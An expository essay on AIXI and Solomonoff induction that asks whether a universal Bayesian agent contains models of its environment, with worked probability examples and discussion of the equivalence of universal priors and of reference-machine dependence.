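# Whether AIXI and other universal Bayesian agents contain models, programs or minds

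## What is AIXI, and what would it mean for it to contain a model?

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that starts with no particular knowledge of its surroundings, receives observations and rewards, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000. He combined Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction from the 1960s, for making predictions, with sequential decision theory, developed by John von Neumann, Richard Bellman and others, for choosing actions. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so it serves as a standard of comparison. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, calls it the gold standard at which practical programs should aim. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, place the theory around it, Universal AI, at the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence.

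AIXI's definition refers to every environment that a computer program could simulate. This does not settle whether the agent contains those environments or models of them, and the people who work on AIXI describe the matter in inconsistent ways.

### Predicting with all programs at once

Solomonoff's theory is about sequence prediction, which means assigning a probability to each possible next symbol given the symbols so far. Hutter treats very different problems as sequence prediction, including continuing the series 1, 4, 9, 16 in an intelligence test and forecasting tomorrow's share prices.

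The theory relies on Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited memory. A universal Turing machine can run the program of any other once it has a description of that other machine. Choose one universal machine, U, as the reference machine. It reads its program bit by bit from left to right, prints output as it goes, and never erases anything it has printed. Now feed it coin flips instead of a program that somebody wrote. Any particular program of ℓ bits turns up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, because each of the ℓ flips has to come out right. The Solomonoff prior M(x) is the probability that the output of this arrangement begins with the string x:

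$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The sum runs over the programs p that make the machine print x and then anything or nothing (hence the asterisk), and it counts each program only up to the bit at which x is complete. A short program can print a million ones in a row, so that string has a comparatively large prior. A million random digits have no program much shorter than one that spells them out, so their prior is tiny. Adding ten bits to a program makes its term in the sum 1,024 times smaller. The length of the shortest program for x is its Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), and M(x) is roughly $2^{-K(x)}$. The probability that the symbol a follows x is M(xa)/M(x).

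M is a semimeasure rather than an ordinary probability distribution, which means M(x0) and M(x1) can add up to less than M(x). This happens because some programs print x and then run forever without printing another symbol. Their weight counts towards M(x) but not towards M(x0) or M(x1).

A computer also can't calculate M(x) exactly, but it can approximate it from below. Leon Lang's *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* describes running all programs in parallel and, whenever one prints x, adding its $2^{-\ell}$ to a running total. The total never falls and converges to M(x), but in general no one can tell how far it still has to go. Functions that a computer can approximate this way are called lower semicomputable.

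One can also start from probabilities rather than programs. Take all the lower semicomputable semimeasures ν, give each a positive weight $w_\nu$, and average them:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(x)$$

This is a universal mixture, and each ν with its weight is a component. The usual weight is $2^{-K(\nu)}$, which again favours any ν with a short description. (The two constructions yield the same prior up to a constant factor; see the next section.) When data x come in, Bayes' rule turns each prior weight into a posterior weight, $w_\nu\,\nu(x)/\xi(x)$. A component's weight rises if it assigned the data a higher probability than the mixture did, and falls if it assigned a lower one.

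This approach is attractive because of a theorem that Solomonoff published in 1978. Suppose the data come from a computable probability distribution μ that the predictor does not know. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) states that, for binary sequences, the expected squared differences between the predictor's probabilities and the true ones, summed over the whole infinite sequence, stay below $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu)$, up to a constant. Because this sum is finite, the errors approach zero.

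### A small update by hand

An agent also acts, so its hypotheses have to cover the effects of its actions. In this theory, an environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next input, given the history of actions and inputs so far.

A simple example is an agent with two buttons, Left and Right, whose only input is a reward of 1 or 0. Its mixture has three environments. In A, Left always gives 1 and Right always gives 0. B is the reverse. In C, each button gives 1 with probability one half. The environments have codes 0, 10 and 11. Each environment's prior weight is 2 to the minus its code length, so the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The agent presses Left and receives a 1.

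| Environment | Prior weight | Probability of a 1 after Left | Product | Posterior weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (Left pays) | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 4/5 |
| B (Right pays) | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C (coin flip) | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/5 |

The products add up to 5/8, the probability that the mixture gave to this reward beforehand. Dividing each product by 5/8 gives the last column. B's weight is now zero, and no later data can raise it. C's weight has only fallen somewhat. A second press of Left now gives a reward with probability 4/5 + 1/5 × 1/2 = 9/10, and a press of Right with probability 1/10.

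If the first press had given no reward, it would have ruled out A instead. B would then have weight 2/3 and C weight 1/3, and Right would give a reward with probability 5/6.

The agent can use these numbers to plan. Suppose it has exactly two presses. If it begins with Left, it expects a reward of 5/8 from the first press. From the second, it expects 9/10 if the first press was rewarded and 5/6 if it was not, provided that it picks the better button each time. The expected total is 5/8 + (5/8 × 9/10) + (3/8 × 5/6), or 1.5. If it begins with Right, the expected total is 1.25. A policy is a function from histories to actions, and the best one here is to press Left, then press Left again if the first press was rewarded and Right if it was not.

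### The action formula

AIXI is this calculation with the three environments replaced by all the programs of the reference machine. In each cycle k the agent takes an action $a_k$ and then receives an input $e_k$, which consists of an observation and a reward $r_k$, up to a last cycle m. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the choice of action in one line. With $a_{1:m}$ short for all the actions from $a_1$ to $a_m$, and $e_{1:m}$ for all the inputs, it comes to this:

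$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\;\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{e_{k+1}}\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\Big[\sum_{t=k}^{m} r_t\Big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum is the mixture, which adds up $2^{-\ell(q)}$ over every program q that would print exactly this series of observations and rewards if it were fed this series of actions. The cycles before k have already happened, so their actions and inputs are the same in every term, and any program that would have printed something else in those cycles contributes nothing. AIXI learns only by excluding programs in this way, so the formula has no separate updating step. It also omits division by the probability of the history, because that would scale the value of every action equally.

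The square bracket contains the reward from now until the end. The sums over the inputs $e_k$ to $e_m$ turn it into an expectation by weighting each possible future input by its probability under the mixture. The maximisations represent the agent's own future choices, assuming it will choose as well then as now. Sums and maximisations have to alternate because the agent's action in cycle k+1 may depend on the input it received in cycle k, just as the second button press above depended on the first reward. Minimax search in chess follows the same pattern, but uses the opponent's best reply where AIXI uses an average.

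The horizon m sets how far ahead the agent counts rewards. In an example from Hutter's 2003 introduction, the only reward in chess comes from winning the game, so an agent that maximises only the reward from its next move will play very badly. Other versions have no last cycle and discount later rewards instead.

Every program q in the formula is deterministic. The formula accounts for chance by summing over many of these programs, because a noisy environment is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones.

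Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, define AIXI as a policy, which is a function that maps each history to an action. The policy is optimal for the universal mixture, meaning that after every history it attains the highest expected reward that the mixture allows. They add that more than one policy can fit the definition, because actions can tie and any way of breaking the tie will do. Kim and Lee (2026) repeat the definition almost word for word in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as the universal Bayesian agent for the mixture over all lower semicomputable environments. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses one kind of mathematical object, a semimeasure whose outputs never depend on later inputs, for both environments and policies. None of these definitions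 specifies what happens between receiving a history and choosing an action.

### A definition that people describe as a procedure

Hutter himself drew attention to this. AIXI, he wrote in the 2012 article, is "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm", and his reason was that a computer can only approach its choices in the limit. (Leike and Hutter later showed that for exact AIXI even this was too generous.)

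The usual descriptions instead present AIXI as carrying out a procedure. In the common informal account, AIXI considers every program that fits its experience, works out the reward each one predicts, and weighs the results. Hutter writes similarly, a few lines from the remark just quoted, that AIXI learns by eliminating Turing machines that conflict with the history. Further on, he writes that AIXI stores everything that has happened to it and constructs models of the world as short programs, which guide its behaviour and so "constitute knowledge for AIXI". The survey *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007) calls AIXI a reinforcement learning algorithm. In *AIXIjs* (2017), which accompanies a software demonstration, the Bayesian agent "maintains" a mixture and "computes" the optimal policy.

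Researchers have called AIXI both model-based and model-free. Kim and Lee class it among the model-based agents, which they describe as "explicitly maintaining and using environment models", and contrast it with their own agent, which predicts its future reward directly. In 2003 Hutter had listed being "model-free" among the properties of a universal agent, and had recommended Solomonoff's approach to prediction partly because it skips the step of learning a model from the data and then predicting from that model. The disagreement is partly about terminology. By "model-free" Hutter meant that the agent's design presupposes no particular environment, whereas Kim and Lee use the word for agents that don't represent an environment at all. But Hutter's remark about skipping a step is a substantive claim that the predictor goes from data to prediction without a model in between.

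Considering, eliminating, storing and maintaining take time and need something to do them, and a formula does none of them. The equation 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 is true although nobody has added the terms one by one. Likewise, AIXI's definition, which includes a sum over programs q, holds for AIXI's choices whether or not anything goes through the programs. These verbs are harmless shorthand in theorems about how much reward AIXI collects, but not when someone infers from them that AIXI knows about the world, holds beliefs or runs simulations of the people it deals with.

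### Three senses of "contain"

The two-button agent helps distinguish what "containing a model" might mean. Its best policy was to press Left, then press Left again if that gave a reward and Right if it didn't.

A model may appear in the definition of an agent. Environments A, B and C appear in the definition here, because the policy is defined as the one that does best on their weighted average. All computable environments appear in the definition of AIXI in the same way. This shows little about whether the agent contains them. The shortest route between two towns is defined by comparison with every other route, but none of the other routes is part of it.

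A model may instead be part of a procedure that realises the agent, where a realisation is any actual process that computes or approximates the policy. One could write a program that stores three numbers as the weights of A, B and C, revises them by Bayes' rule after each reward, and searches through the possible futures. This program would have a world model in a full sense, meaning a structure inside the agent from which one can read off the effects of its possible actions, including those it does not take. After a rewarded press of Left, for instance, one could find from its memory that pressing Right would have been rewarded with probability 1/10. One could also write the policy on a card, in the nine words quoted above. Following the card produces the same button presses, but nobody could discover from it how likely Right was to be rewarded. Whether the agent contains a model in this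 sense therefore depends on which realisation is meant. No such card exists for AIXI, since its policy covers infinitely many histories. Whether everything that realised or approximated AIXI would have to hold the hypotheses one by one is a substantial mathematical question.

An agent might also contain a model in the sense that an observer who sees only its histories and actions could work out what it expects, whatever the mechanism. This fails in the two-button example. If A has a weight of 0.6, B has a weight of 0.4 and C is left out, the best policy for two presses is the same as before, so the agent's behaviour does not reveal whether the mixture included C, the coin-flip environment.

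The difficulty is general. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that, when only finitely many cycles count, every deterministic policy is the unique best one for some Bayesian mixture, at least along the histories that the policy itself can lead to. For example, we can make always pressing Right optimal by shrinking the weights of A, B and C to a tenth of what they were and adding a fourth environment with weight 9/10. This environment gives a reward with probability 1/2 on each press as long as the agent has pressed only Right, and never gives one again once the agent has pressed Left. Right is then optimal for both presses, even if the first gives no reward. The fact that some mixture makes an agent's behaviour optimal is therefore no evidence about the agent, because it holds for any behaviour. To recover a model from behaviour, we have to restrict the eligible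 mixtures or observe the agent under more than one goal.

### Three readings of the hypotheses

The literature supports three accounts of what AIXI's hypotheses are, which is a separate question from where a model might be.

On the program reading, AIXI's hypotheses are deterministic programs that print the data. Hutter's one-line formula suggests this reading because its last sum runs over programs. So does his description of elimination, in which a program either reproduces the history or is discarded. The coin-flip environment C then corresponds to a great many hypotheses, one for each possible list of results.

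On the distribution reading, the hypotheses are probability distributions over data, as in the mixture ξ. C is then a single hypothesis that doesn't predict any observation with certainty, so evidence can gradually lower its weight without refuting it.

On the function reading, there is no fact to settle, because only the predictions are real features of the inductor and the components are a way of writing them down. The example shows why someone might hold this view. We can replace B and C with a single environment D, with weight 1/2, which tosses a hidden coin at the start and then behaves forever like B or forever like C. After Left has paid once, A has weight 4/5 and D has weight 1/5. D must now be behaving like C, so the predicted probability that Left pays again is 9/10, the same as with three environments. The two lists give the same predictions after every possible history.

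In the comments on Lang's introduction, one reader held that once the mixture is chosen, the rest is notation, and that what one calls a hypothesis cannot matter if the predictions are the same. Lang had first said that the choice of list can make a practical difference, and he withdrew the word "practical". He still thought the two lists were different, because putting all the weight on an environment such as D means claiming that the world itself tosses a coin, while dividing it between B and C means being unsure which world one is in. Another commenter pointed out that some variants of AIXI use the posterior weights as well as the predictions, so the choice of list can change what those agents do. The commenter thought this was arguably a defect in them.

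## Are the hypotheses programs or probability distributions?

In one version of Solomonoff induction the hypotheses are programs that print the data, and in another they are programs that assign the data a probability. The two versions give exactly the same predictions, though it isn't obvious why. In Yudkowsky's (2021) *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction*, even the character who explains the theory can't see the reason. The proof is short, and it also shows how little we can tell from the predictions about which hypotheses produced them.

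### Two ways to build the prior

The version with printing programs comes from Solomonoff's 1964 paper. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg notes in *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) that the paper put forward several models, including a weighted sum over all computable probability measures. The weighted sum is still usually credited to Leonid Levin, who made the theory mathematically rigorous around 1970.

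Solomonoff's construction works with any monotone machine T, that is, any machine that reads and prints in one direction only, as the reference machine does. When T runs on coin flips, the probability that its output begins with x is

$$\lambda_T(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,T(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Setting T to the reference machine U gives the Solomonoff prior M. A hypothesis here is an input string p, which is either consistent with the data or eliminated by it.

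Levin's construction is the universal mixture, $\xi(x) = \sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(x)$, where the $\nu_i$ are a numbered list of lower semicomputable semimeasures. The weights $w_i$ must be positive and lower semicomputable, and add up to at most 1. Each hypothesis is now one of the $\nu_i$, which may give $x$ any probability from 0 to 1.

An older result of Levin's connects programs and probability distributions. When a monotone machine runs on coin flips, the probabilities of its outputs form a lower semicomputable semimeasure, and every lower semicomputable semimeasure comes from some monotone machine in this way. One can therefore replace any such distribution with a deterministic machine that reads random bits.

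### Three flips of a fair coin

Suppose that on some reference machine the codeword 0110 means "copy the rest of the input to the output". Three random bits follow it, and 1 stands for heads. Given the codeword, each of the eight possible inputs, from 0110000 to 0110111, has probability 1/8.

On the program reading, a head on the first flip eliminates the four inputs that print a 0 first. Two of the remaining four print another 1, so the probability of a second head is 1/2. On the distribution reading, there is only one hypothesis, and no series of flips can refute it because it gives heads and tails a probability of 1/2 each on every flip.

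| Flips so far | Strings still standing | Share of each | Probability the coin distribution gave these flips | Probability that the next is heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 1/8 | 1 | 1/2 |
| heads | 4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| heads, heads | 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The two readings also agree when the coin competes with another hypothesis. Suppose the same machine also has a six-bit program that prints 1s forever. The coin's four-bit codeword gives it a starting weight of 1/16, four times the six-bit program's 1/64. Then three heads (1s) come up. On the distribution reading, Bayes' rule multiplies the coin's weight by 1/8, which leaves 1/128, and multiplies the six-bit program's weight by 1, so the six-bit program now has twice the coin's weight. On the program reading, the three heads eliminate seven of the coin's eight possible three-bit inputs. The codeword and the remaining input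 together make a seven-bit program with weight 1/128, while the six-bit program keeps its 1/64. On both readings, the probability of a fourth head is 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1, or 5/6. A gradual loss of confidence in one hypothesis on the distribution reading therefore corresponds to the elimination of most of a family of hypotheses on the program reading.

The example also shows that the shortest hypothesis keeps growing with noisy data on the program reading, but not on the distribution reading. The shortest way to print three particular flips with this codeword takes 7 bits, and a hundred flips take 104, so the surviving program gets about one bit longer with every observation. This growth doesn't penalize the coin, because the number of inputs doubles each time their individual weight halves, and the $2^{100}$ inputs of 104 bits still have a total weight of 1/16. On the distribution reading,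 the description of the coin stays at four bits. The other hundred bits record how the flips came out, and the question is only whether to count that record as part of the hypothesis.

A surviving program also doesn't predict the next flip. After 0110111 has printed its three 1s, the machine has to read another bit, which is a fresh coin flip. A deterministic hypothesis about the coin's whole future would need an infinite input, and any single infinite series of fair flips has probability zero. If the hypotheses are programs, one can give the coin nonzero weight only by grouping its inputs into a family, such as all those that begin with 0110, and that family has the same weight as the distribution.

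### The proof that the two constructions give the same priors

Textbooks had long called Solomonoff priors and universal mixtures equivalent in a loose sense. Each prior is at least some positive constant times the other, but the constant can be small, and the two priors may differ on every string. In *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) proved the stronger result that every Solomonoff prior exactly equals some universal mixture, and every universal mixture exactly equals the Solomonoff prior of some machine.

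Their argument from programs to mixtures starts from how a universal machine works. List all monotone machines as $T_1, T_2, T_3$ and so on, and give each $T_i$ a codeword $I(i)$, chosen so that no codeword is the beginning of another. When U reads $I(i)$ followed by p, it does whatever $T_i$ does with p. Every input that makes U print anything has this form, so it splits in exactly one way into a codeword and a remainder. Its length is the sum of the two lengths, and the sum over programs falls apart accordingly:

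$$M(x) = \sum_i \;\sum_{p\,:\,T_i(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(I(i))}\,2^{-\ell(p)} = \sum_i 2^{-\ell(I(i))}\,\lambda_{T_i}(x)$$

The right-hand side is a mixture with weights $2^{-\ell(I(i))}$, which add up to at most 1 because no codeword is a prefix of another. By Levin's result, its components $\lambda_{T_i}$ include every lower semicomputable semimeasure.

The other direction starts from a mixture with given weights and builds a machine to match. The weights need not be powers of two, but since they are lower semicomputable, a computer can approach each of them from below and record every rise as a sum of powers of two. Suppose the approximations to $w_5$ climb from 0 to 1/4 and then to 3/8. The rises are 1/4 and 1/8, so $T_5$ gets one codeword of two bits and another of three. A theorem about codes guarantees that, as long as all the weights together come to at most 1, one can hand out codewords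 of the required lengths one after another without any codeword beginning another. The new machine runs $T_5$ whenever it reads either of $T_5$'s codewords. Coin flips produce one of them with probability 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8, which is the weight that $T_5$'s semimeasure had in the mixture. Doing the same for every component yields a machine whose Solomonoff prior is the given mixture. (The theorem leaves out the empty string, to which M always gives probability 1 and a universal mixture always gives less.)

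In *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability*, Sterkenburg (2017) found and closed a small gap in this second half. The new machine has to be able to run every monotone machine, but the construction only ensures that it can run at least one machine for each semimeasure. Different machines can produce the same semimeasure, so there might be some that the new machine can't run. The repair is to take any universal machine V and put it in the list at a place where V's own semimeasure belongs. The new machine can then run V, and therefore every machine V can run.

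The step from programs to mixtures groups the terms of the sum without changing them. The same grouping works in AIXI's action formula, where each program q also receives the agent's actions, because q still consists of a codeword and a remainder. So AIXI's behaviour can't be evidence for the program reading over the distribution reading. The grouping also doesn't show that the terms must be evaluated one at a time, and some smaller mixtures have shortcuts that avoid this.

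The non-equivalence in the paper's title refers to a further result, that some universally dominant semimeasures are not universal mixtures. A semimeasure δ is universally dominant if it is lower semicomputable and, for every lower semicomputable semimeasure μ, there is a constant c > 0 such that δ(x) ≥ cμ(x) for all x. Every universal mixture is dominant, since μ's weight in the mixture can serve as c. In any Solomonoff prior, some probability is lost at every step, because for each program that prints x and continues there is a slightly longer one that runs it, counts the symbols, and stops after x. Wood and colleagues take a dominant semimeasure, set its values on the strings 0 and 1 to 1/2 each, and halve its values on all longer strings. The result is still dominant, because each new value is at least half the old one. But no probability is lost at the first symbol, so it can't be a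 universal mixture.

This counterexample is artificial and differs from a mixture only in a technicality. It matters here because the convergence theorems need only dominance, so a function can have the property that makes universal induction work without being a weighted sum over all the hypotheses. Wood and colleagues leave open whether the additional structure of a true mixture is useful.

### The mixture is one of its own components

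Because the weights are lower semicomputable, a computer can approximate the whole sum ξ from below. So ξ is itself a lower semicomputable semimeasure, and since the sum runs over all of these, ξ occurs in it. For some index k,

$$\xi(x) = w_k\,\xi(x) + \sum_{i \ne k} w_i\,\nu_i(x)$$

This is an ordinary equation rather than an infinite regress. If $w_k$ is 1/10, the weighted sum of the other components is always nine tenths of ξ, so dividing that sum by 0.9 gives ξ. In terms of programs, one of U's codewords stands for U itself, and putting this codeword before a program doesn't change what the program does.

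The component always predicts exactly as well as the mixture does, so no data can confirm or disconfirm it. Its posterior weight is $w_k\,\xi(x)/\xi(x)$, which is always $w_k$. It is also only a predictor, with nothing in it that chooses actions, so it isn't a model of an agent.

The smaller class of computable probability measures does not contain its own mixture. That mixture, which Sterkenburg's 2026 chapter considers, converges on the true probabilities whenever a computable measure generates the data, but it isn't computable itself. The philosopher Hilary Putnam found the underlying reason in 1963, when he was criticising Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a logic of induction. For any computable predictor, we can construct a computable sequence that it never learns by always choosing a next symbol to which it gives a probability of at most 1/2. For example, Laplace's rule of succession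 predicts a 1 with probability (number of 1s + 1)/(number of symbols + 2). This starts at 1/2, so we can choose 0. The rule then gives 1 a probability of 1/3, so we choose 1. The counts are now equal again, and repeating these steps produces 010101…, in which the rule never gives the correct next symbol a probability above 1/2.

Putnam's argument fails for lower semicomputable semimeasures because a computer that approximates the values from below may never determine which symbol has the lower probability. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, presents the move to this larger class as an escape from the argument, but an incomplete one. The predictions are ratios, M(xa)/M(x), and when the approximations to both numbers rise, their ratio can rise or fall. So the prior is lower semicomputable, but the predictor derived from it is not.

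### One prior, many lists of hypotheses

The hidden-coin environment D showed that two lists of hypotheses can give the same predictions. In a universal mixture, even the same list with different weights can give the same predictions, because some components are themselves mixtures of others. Suppose that $\nu_7$ is half $\nu_3$ and half $\nu_5$, and has weight 0.10. Moving 0.08 of that weight to $\nu_3$ and $\nu_5$, 0.04 to each, leaves ξ unchanged and every weight positive. But $\nu_7$ now has weight 0.02, and has gone from a fairly serious hypothesis to a marginal one.

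Sterkenburg's 2017 paper uses this freedom against an argument for the usual weights, $2^{-K(\nu)}$. Hutter had argued that the mixture with these weights is the best universal mixture, essentially because no other lower semicomputable weights can exceed them by more than a constant factor. Sterkenburg proves that every universal mixture can be written with weights of this kind. The list of hypotheses includes the mixture with weights $2^{-K}$ itself, and the proof spreads that component's weight over the hypotheses it mixes. He concludes that the supposed optimality is "meaningless". The same freedom affects the posterior weights, so which hypothesis AIXI believes most after seeing some data depends on the choice of list.

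Even the rule that shorter programs get more weight depends on how one writes the prior. If the fair coin that feeds the machine is replaced with one that lands on 1 two thirds of the time, the input 111 has probability 8/27 and the input 000 only 1/27, although they are equally long. Sterkenburg proves that, across all universal machines, the biased coin yields exactly the same set of priors as the fair one. The result holds for any computable source of bits that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability and can produce every codeword of the machine. To keep the same prior after changing the coin, one has to change the machine too. But since both coins give the same set, he argues, one can't derive a preference for simplicity, or equal weights for equally long programs, just from the definition's use of a fair coin.

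*Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg 2016) instead interprets the prior as expressing an assumption of effectiveness, roughly that a computable process generates the data. Sterkenburg's 2018 book supports this with a comparison to a theorem of the statistician Bruno de Finetti. Some predictors ignore the order of past symbols and look only at how many 0s and 1s there were. De Finetti proved that the probabilities behind any such predictor are a mixture over coins of every possible bias. He took this as a reason to drop talk of unknown biases and speak only of a person's judgements of symmetry. The theorem can also be read the other way, as showing that a predictor that ignores order in effect assumes that the data come from a coin. Sterkenburg reads the result of Wood and colleagues in this second way, so that a prior usually described in terms of random programs and compression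 carries an assumption about where data come from.

He also says where the comparison fails, which matters more for the question of what AIXI contains. In de Finetti's theorem, the coins are a separate, more basic class from which one can build all the order-ignoring predictors. Solomonoff's theory has only one class, and the mixture belongs to it, so the corresponding theorem doesn't identify a set of basic hypotheses into which each prior can be uniquely decomposed.

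The components can also be treated as competing forecasters whose advice the mixture combines, rather than as claims about the world, and Sterkenburg does this in his 2026 chapter. A forecaster's loss on each symbol is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave that symbol, and its total loss is the sum over all symbols. On every sequence, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of component i by at most $-\log w_i$, where $w_i$ is the component's weight. With base-2 logarithms and a weight of 1/1024, this is ten bits over the whole future. The guarantee holds even if no component is true and no computable process generates the data, so an agent could accept it without believing anything about its surroundings.

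Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) write in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that, from a purely utilitarian point of view, only the predictions matter, not the models. This is close to the function reading, but it is only about what is useful. The function reading is the stronger claim that there is no fact about the models. The results on rewriting support this stronger claim for the weights of any one prior. They show that the prior alone doesn't determine how much belief to assign to a coin and how much to a fixed string of results, but they don't show that the difference between the two is unreal.

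### What is a program if the machine is a free choice?

If the hypotheses are programs, each one is a string of bits, but a string such as 0110 means "copy the input" only on a machine that interprets it that way. Nothing in the theory makes one universal machine the right one.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) contrasts "natural" with "gruesome" machines. The name "gruesome" alludes to "grue", a colour invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, which applies to observed things that are green and unobserved things that are blue. On a natural machine, the program for endless 0s is shorter than the program for ten 0s followed by 1s, and on a gruesome machine it is longer. A gruesome machine is easy to build from an ordinary universal machine U. The one-bit program 0 prints ten 0s and then 1s for ever, and a program made of the bit 1 followed by any string q does whatever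 U does with q. The new machine can run everything that U can, with each of U's programs only one bit longer. Suppose that U gives ten 0s a prior probability of 1/10. The new machine gives them 1/2 + 1/20, or 0.55, of which 0.5 comes from the program 0. After ten 0s it therefore predicts a 1 with a probability of at least 10/11.

The equivalence theorem shows that this freedom extends to every permitted set of weights, since Wood and colleagues can build a machine that has any such set. Sterkenburg observes in his 2018 book that choosing a universal machine is therefore the same as choosing a Bayesian prior over effective hypotheses. Because the choice of machine already expresses beliefs, the machine doesn't provide a neutral measure of simplicity. Solomonoff long regarded the dependence on the machine as a serious flaw and looked for an objective one. Sterkenburg also recounts how Markus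 Müller tried to remove the dependence in 2010 by letting universal machines emulate one another at random and looking for a stable long-run distribution over them. No such distribution exists, and Müller concluded that no similar approach could work.

The standard reply is the invariance theorem. Any universal machine can emulate any other once it has read a fixed string of instructions, so the shortest programs for a string on two machines differ in length by at most a constant, and the two priors differ by at most a constant factor. In the gruesome example, an eleventh 0 eliminates the program 0. After that, the new prior is exactly half of U's prior for every continuation, so their predictions are identical. But the same construction works with a million 0s instead of ten. The constant depends on the pair of machines and can be arbitrarily large, so the theorem doesn't determine how much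 data is enough for the predictions to agree.

A convergence result strengthens the reply. Neth explains that each Solomonoff prior dominates every other, so David Blackwell and Lester Dubins's 1962 theorem applies to them. To apply it, he first rescales the priors into proper probability measures, or treats the missing probability as the chance that the data stop. Two people who start from different machines should then each be certain that their disagreement will shrink to zero as the data come in. Certainty here means probability 1, so exceptions are possible. Sterkenburg proves in the 2018 book that for every universal machine, there is another machine and an infinite sequence on which the predictions based on the two machines never converge.

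Neth's dilemma comes from combining this reply with the answer to a different objection. Critics also complain that the Solomonoff prior is uncomputable, and its defenders answer that it has computable approximations. Neth argues that these approximations do not always converge with one another. The defenders can therefore either insist on convergence and accept that the theory can't guide any actual reasoner, or turn to the approximations and let the choice of machine make a lasting difference. Anyone building a version of AIXI faces this dilemma directly, because they have to use something computable and so can't simply rely on the convergence of the ideal priors to excuse their choice of machine.

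In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett argues that what software does depends on the hardware that interprets it, so claims about the intelligence of software by itself have no objective content. He calls this error computational dualism because it treats software and hardware the way traditional dualism treats mind and body. AIXI is open to this criticism because its programs do nothing until a reference machine interprets them. Bennett proposes describing cognition as part of the environment instead of as a policy that acts on the environment through an interpreter.

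The objection that hypotheses depend on the choice of universal machine is fair against the program reading, because a program has no meaning or length without a machine. It has less force against the distribution reading, because a fair coin gives three heads a probability of 1/8 whatever the machine. Only the prior weight of the fair-coin hypothesis depends on the machine, and by the invariance theorem no universal machine can make that weight zero. A predictor's total loss from a bad weighting is therefore limited to a fixed amount. An agent has no such protection, because a bad weighting can stop it from ever taking the actions that would correct the weighting, as happens with what Leike and Hutter call a dogmatic prior.

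## Can the mixture be computed without listing its hypotheses?

A sum over hypotheses sometimes has a shortcut that gives the total without the separate terms. The simplest example is the counting formula from Putnam's argument, Laplace's rule of succession. Suppose a coin lands on 1 with an unknown probability θ, its bias, and every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. This is a mixture with infinitely many components, one for each bias. After the flips 1, 1, 0, 1, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each bias by θ³(1 − θ), the probability that it gave to those flips. The probability of another 1 is the average of θ under the new weights:

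$$\frac{\int_0^1 \theta\cdot\theta^3(1-\theta)\,d\theta}{\int_0^1 \theta^3(1-\theta)\,d\theta}=\frac{1/30}{1/20}=\frac{2}{3}$$

After n flips with k ones, the same calculation gives (k+1)/(n+2). A device can therefore make all of the mixture's predictions with two counters and one division.

### Does a counter contain the biases?

Someone who knows the mathematics can calculate the weights of the biases from the counters. For example, after three 1s and one 0, the biases above 1/2 have a combined weight of 13/16. But the device never does this calculation and does not need the result.

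Drawing balls from an urn can reproduce the probabilities in Laplace's rule without any arithmetic. The urn starts with one white ball and one black ball, and each ball drawn at random is returned with another of the same colour. After k white balls in n draws, the urn holds k+1 white balls out of n+2, so the probability of drawing white next is (k+1)/(n+2). The mixture over coin biases describes the urn's behaviour exactly, even though the urn doesn't contain a set of coins with different biases.

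A program could instead store a separate weight for each of a thousand evenly spaced biases and update them all after every flip. Its predictions would be practically the same as those of the counters. If we then learn that the coin's bias is at least 1/2, we can set the program's weights for all smaller biases to zero, which raises the probability of another 1 from 0.67 to about 0.73. The counters have no place for this information. We could set them to eighteen 1s in 24 flips to match the new probability, but after one more 1 they would give 0.741 and the stored weights 0.752.

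The two devices compute the same function, since they give the same prediction for every possible series of flips. But they implement it differently, which matters when someone interferes with them or wants to use them for another purpose. So a predictor can match a mixture's outputs without containing the mixture's components.

### A recursion over trees

Coins are an easy case because the order of the results doesn't matter. In 1995, Frans Willems and colleagues found a shortcut, called context tree weighting, for a much larger class of hypotheses. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) adapted it for an agent.

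The hypotheses are prediction suffix trees, in which the probability of the next bit depends on how the sequence so far ends. In one example, the tree has three leaves, for sequences ending in 1, in 10 and in 00. The sequence 1110 ends in 10, and the leaf for 10 assigns a probability of 0.3 to the next bit being 1.

Simpler trees get more weight. A tree's code lists its nodes starting from the root, with 1 for each branching and 0 for each leaf, leaving out any leaves at the maximum depth. If the maximum depth is 3, the example tree has the five-bit code 10100 and therefore a weight of $2^{-5}$.

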